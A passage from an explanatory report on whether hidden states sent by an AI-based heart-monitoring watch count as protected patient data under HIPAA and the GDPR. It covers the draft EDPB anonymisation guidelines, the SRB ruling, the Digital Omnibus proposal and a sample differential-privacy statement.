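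- **Sensitivity assumed without clipping.** Someone may have measured it on typical patients, in which case it fails for the unusual ones.
- **"Trained with differential privacy", offered to the wearer.** That noise protects the patients in the training data.
- **"Raw data never leaves the device", offered as proof.** The hidden states may leave, and so may the diagnosis.
- **A leak measured only by correlation or by one old attack.** The states may still be easy to invert.
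- **A promise that nobody can ever be re-identified.** Differential privacy limits the risk but doesn't remove it.

### Hidden states under US law

If a hidden state legally counts as patient data, the rules on access, sharing and breaches apply to it as they do to a medical record. HIPAA, the main US law on medical privacy, covers health insurers, most care providers and the contractors that handle data for them. It usually doesn't cover a company that sells watches directly to the public, but it does cover a hospital that gives the same watch to its patients.

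HIPAA's Privacy Rule offers two routes for turning patient data into de-identified data, which it no longer protects.

Under Safe Harbor, the hospital must remove 18 kinds of identifier and have no actual knowledge that anyone could use the remaining data to identify a patient. The list includes names, dates more exact than the year, device serial numbers and any other unique identifying characteristic. A state stored with the time and the watch's serial number therefore fails. The state's 64 numbers alone are harder to judge. They don't look like an identifier, but they may count as a unique identifying characteristic if they reflect the shape of a patient's heartbeat. If the hospital's own tests have linked states to patients, it would also struggle to claim that it had no actual knowledge.

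Under Expert Determination, a qualified expert must find that the risk of an expected recipient identifying someone is very small and document how they reached that conclusion. This route suits hidden states better because the expert can use the results of re-identification tests. The rule sets no numerical threshold for "very small", and no particular ε automatically satisfies the rule.

### Hidden states under EU law

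The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. The test for whether someone is identifiable takes into account all the means reasonably likely to be used to identify them. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, explained this test in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). The EDPB took comments until 30 October 2026, so the final text may differ.

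In the draft, identifying someone means distinguishing them from others so that they can be treated differently. If the manufacturer files a wearer's states under a random code and uses them to send her alerts, she is identified, even without her name. Her states are personal data even if nobody reconstructs her pulse from them, so arguments about whether hidden states are invertible, including the injectivity theorem for transformers, don't settle the legal question. A state that reveals atrial fibrillation is also health data, which is subject to stricter rules.

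The same hidden states can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another. A cloud company that processes them on the manufacturer's behalf has to treat them as the manufacturer does, even if it doesn't hold patients' names. A research institute that receives them for its own purposes can judge whether they are anonymous based on its own means of identifying people. But it can't rely only on a contract that forbids re-identification, and the EDPB warns against assuming that nobody would be motivated to try.

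The draft has three criteria for testing a dataset. No record should be unique, nobody should be able to link a record to other data about the same person, and nobody should be able to draw a specific and meaningful inference about someone from it. Data is anonymous if it meets all three, and otherwise needs further analysis. Hidden states fail the first criterion because almost every list of 64 detailed numbers is unique.

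The draft suggests testing whether an inference comes from someone's data by producing the dataset again without that person and checking whether the inference still works. This test is close to the idea behind differential privacy, and it suits a trained model well. It is of little use for a wearer's hidden state, because the state doesn't exist without her data.

A dataset counts as anonymous only if the chance of identification is insignificant for every person in it. An attack that works on a single person can therefore be enough to disqualify the dataset, even if the average chance is low. An exception applies when an attack gets one employee's salary right but the attacker can't tell which employee's. This exception is unlikely to cover text recovered from hidden states, because Słowikowski and Majewski showed that the attacker can check which reconstructions are right.

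Patients in the training data are protected if the model itself is anonymous. Under the EDPB's opinion of December 2024, a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, and authorities must decide case by case. To qualify, the likelihood of extracting training patients' data from the model and the likelihood of obtaining it through queries, even by accident, must both be insignificant. Tests like T2 and T4 are directly relevant to this requirement. If the heart monitor's model failed them, every watch sold would arguably contain other patients' personal data.

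### The SRB ruling and the proposed changes

The idea that the answer depends on who holds the data comes from the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice. According to its press release on *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It passed some of the comments, pseudonymised, to the consultancy Deloitte without telling the writers it would. They complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions.

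In September 2025, the Court held that pseudonymised data is not personal data in all cases and for everyone. If Deloitte really couldn't identify the writers, the comments might not have been personal data in its hands. But the Board still had to tell people who would receive their data. That duty arises when an organisation collects the data, so what counts is whether the collector can identify people. (The case concerned the data protection law for EU institutions, but the EDPB applies its reasoning to the GDPR.)

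When a watch manufacturer collects pulse readings, it therefore has to tell wearers where the data will go, even if it sends only hidden states and the recipient could never identify anyone.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed narrowing the definition of personal data as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, information that could identify someone would not necessarily have counted as personal. That might have taken some hidden states outside the GDPR. The EDPB and EDPS (2026) urged lawmakers to reject the change in February 2026, and in July the MEP drafting the European Parliament's position also opposed it (Tar, 2026, *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker*).

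The member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). They would keep the current definition and, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026), add wording on pseudonymisation and on when a person is identifiable. An earlier Council draft covered passing pseudonymised data to someone who can identify the people in it, which could matter to a manufacturer that shares embeddings.

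None of this is law yet. Parliament expects to settle its position around February 2027, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), and then has to negotiate with the member states. A manufacturer designing a product now should assume the existing definition will stay.

### The heart monitor's statement

Suppose the manufacturer trained the monitor's model on recordings from 20,000 patients, and each watch sends its server one noisy state a minute. The network has the proven limits from the earlier calculations, and the noise in each number is 0.37.

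| | Patients in the training data | The wearer |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy unit | Everything from one patient, added or removed | One second of pulse readings, replaced |
| ε and δ | 8 and 10⁻⁶ | 1 and 10⁻⁵ |
| Releases covered | The finished model and 12 trial runs | Every state the watch sends |
| Where the noise goes in | Each training step, on the manufacturer's computers | The copy of the state that the watch sends |
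| Basis for the sensitivity | Clipping of each patient's whole contribution | Proven limits on how far readings can move the state |
| Outside the guarantee | Staff who handle the recordings; later retraining | Any rhythm that lasts; the exact state saved on the watch; alerts; the time and account attached to each state |
| Evidence to publish | An audit with planted patients; membership results for the most exposed 1% | Attacks on a day of states; an audit of the noise; missed cases and false alarms with the noise on |
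| Legal status in the EU | Depends on the extraction and query tests | Health data, for the manufacturer and its cloud company |

The wearer's ε of 1 covers only one second, so it does not mean that she is better protected than the training patients, whose ε is 8. For everything that a single state reveals about her, ε is about 14. For the 1,440 states that her watch sends in a day, it is about 5,600, which is no guarantee. The statement should give both of these figures next to the 1.

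The guarantee for training patients isn't strong in theory either. In the worst case, an attacker who is initially 10% sure that a patient's recordings were in the training data could become 99.7% sure. The statement should therefore include the audit and the membership tests.

If the manufacturer keeps all processing on the watch, the watch sends no hidden states, so the wearer's column needs no ε. The column would instead list who can read the watch's storage, backups and alerts.

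For the version that sends states, the manufacturer could tell wearers: "The data sent to our server can reveal that you have atrial fibrillation and how your heart behaves over the day, but very little about any single second."
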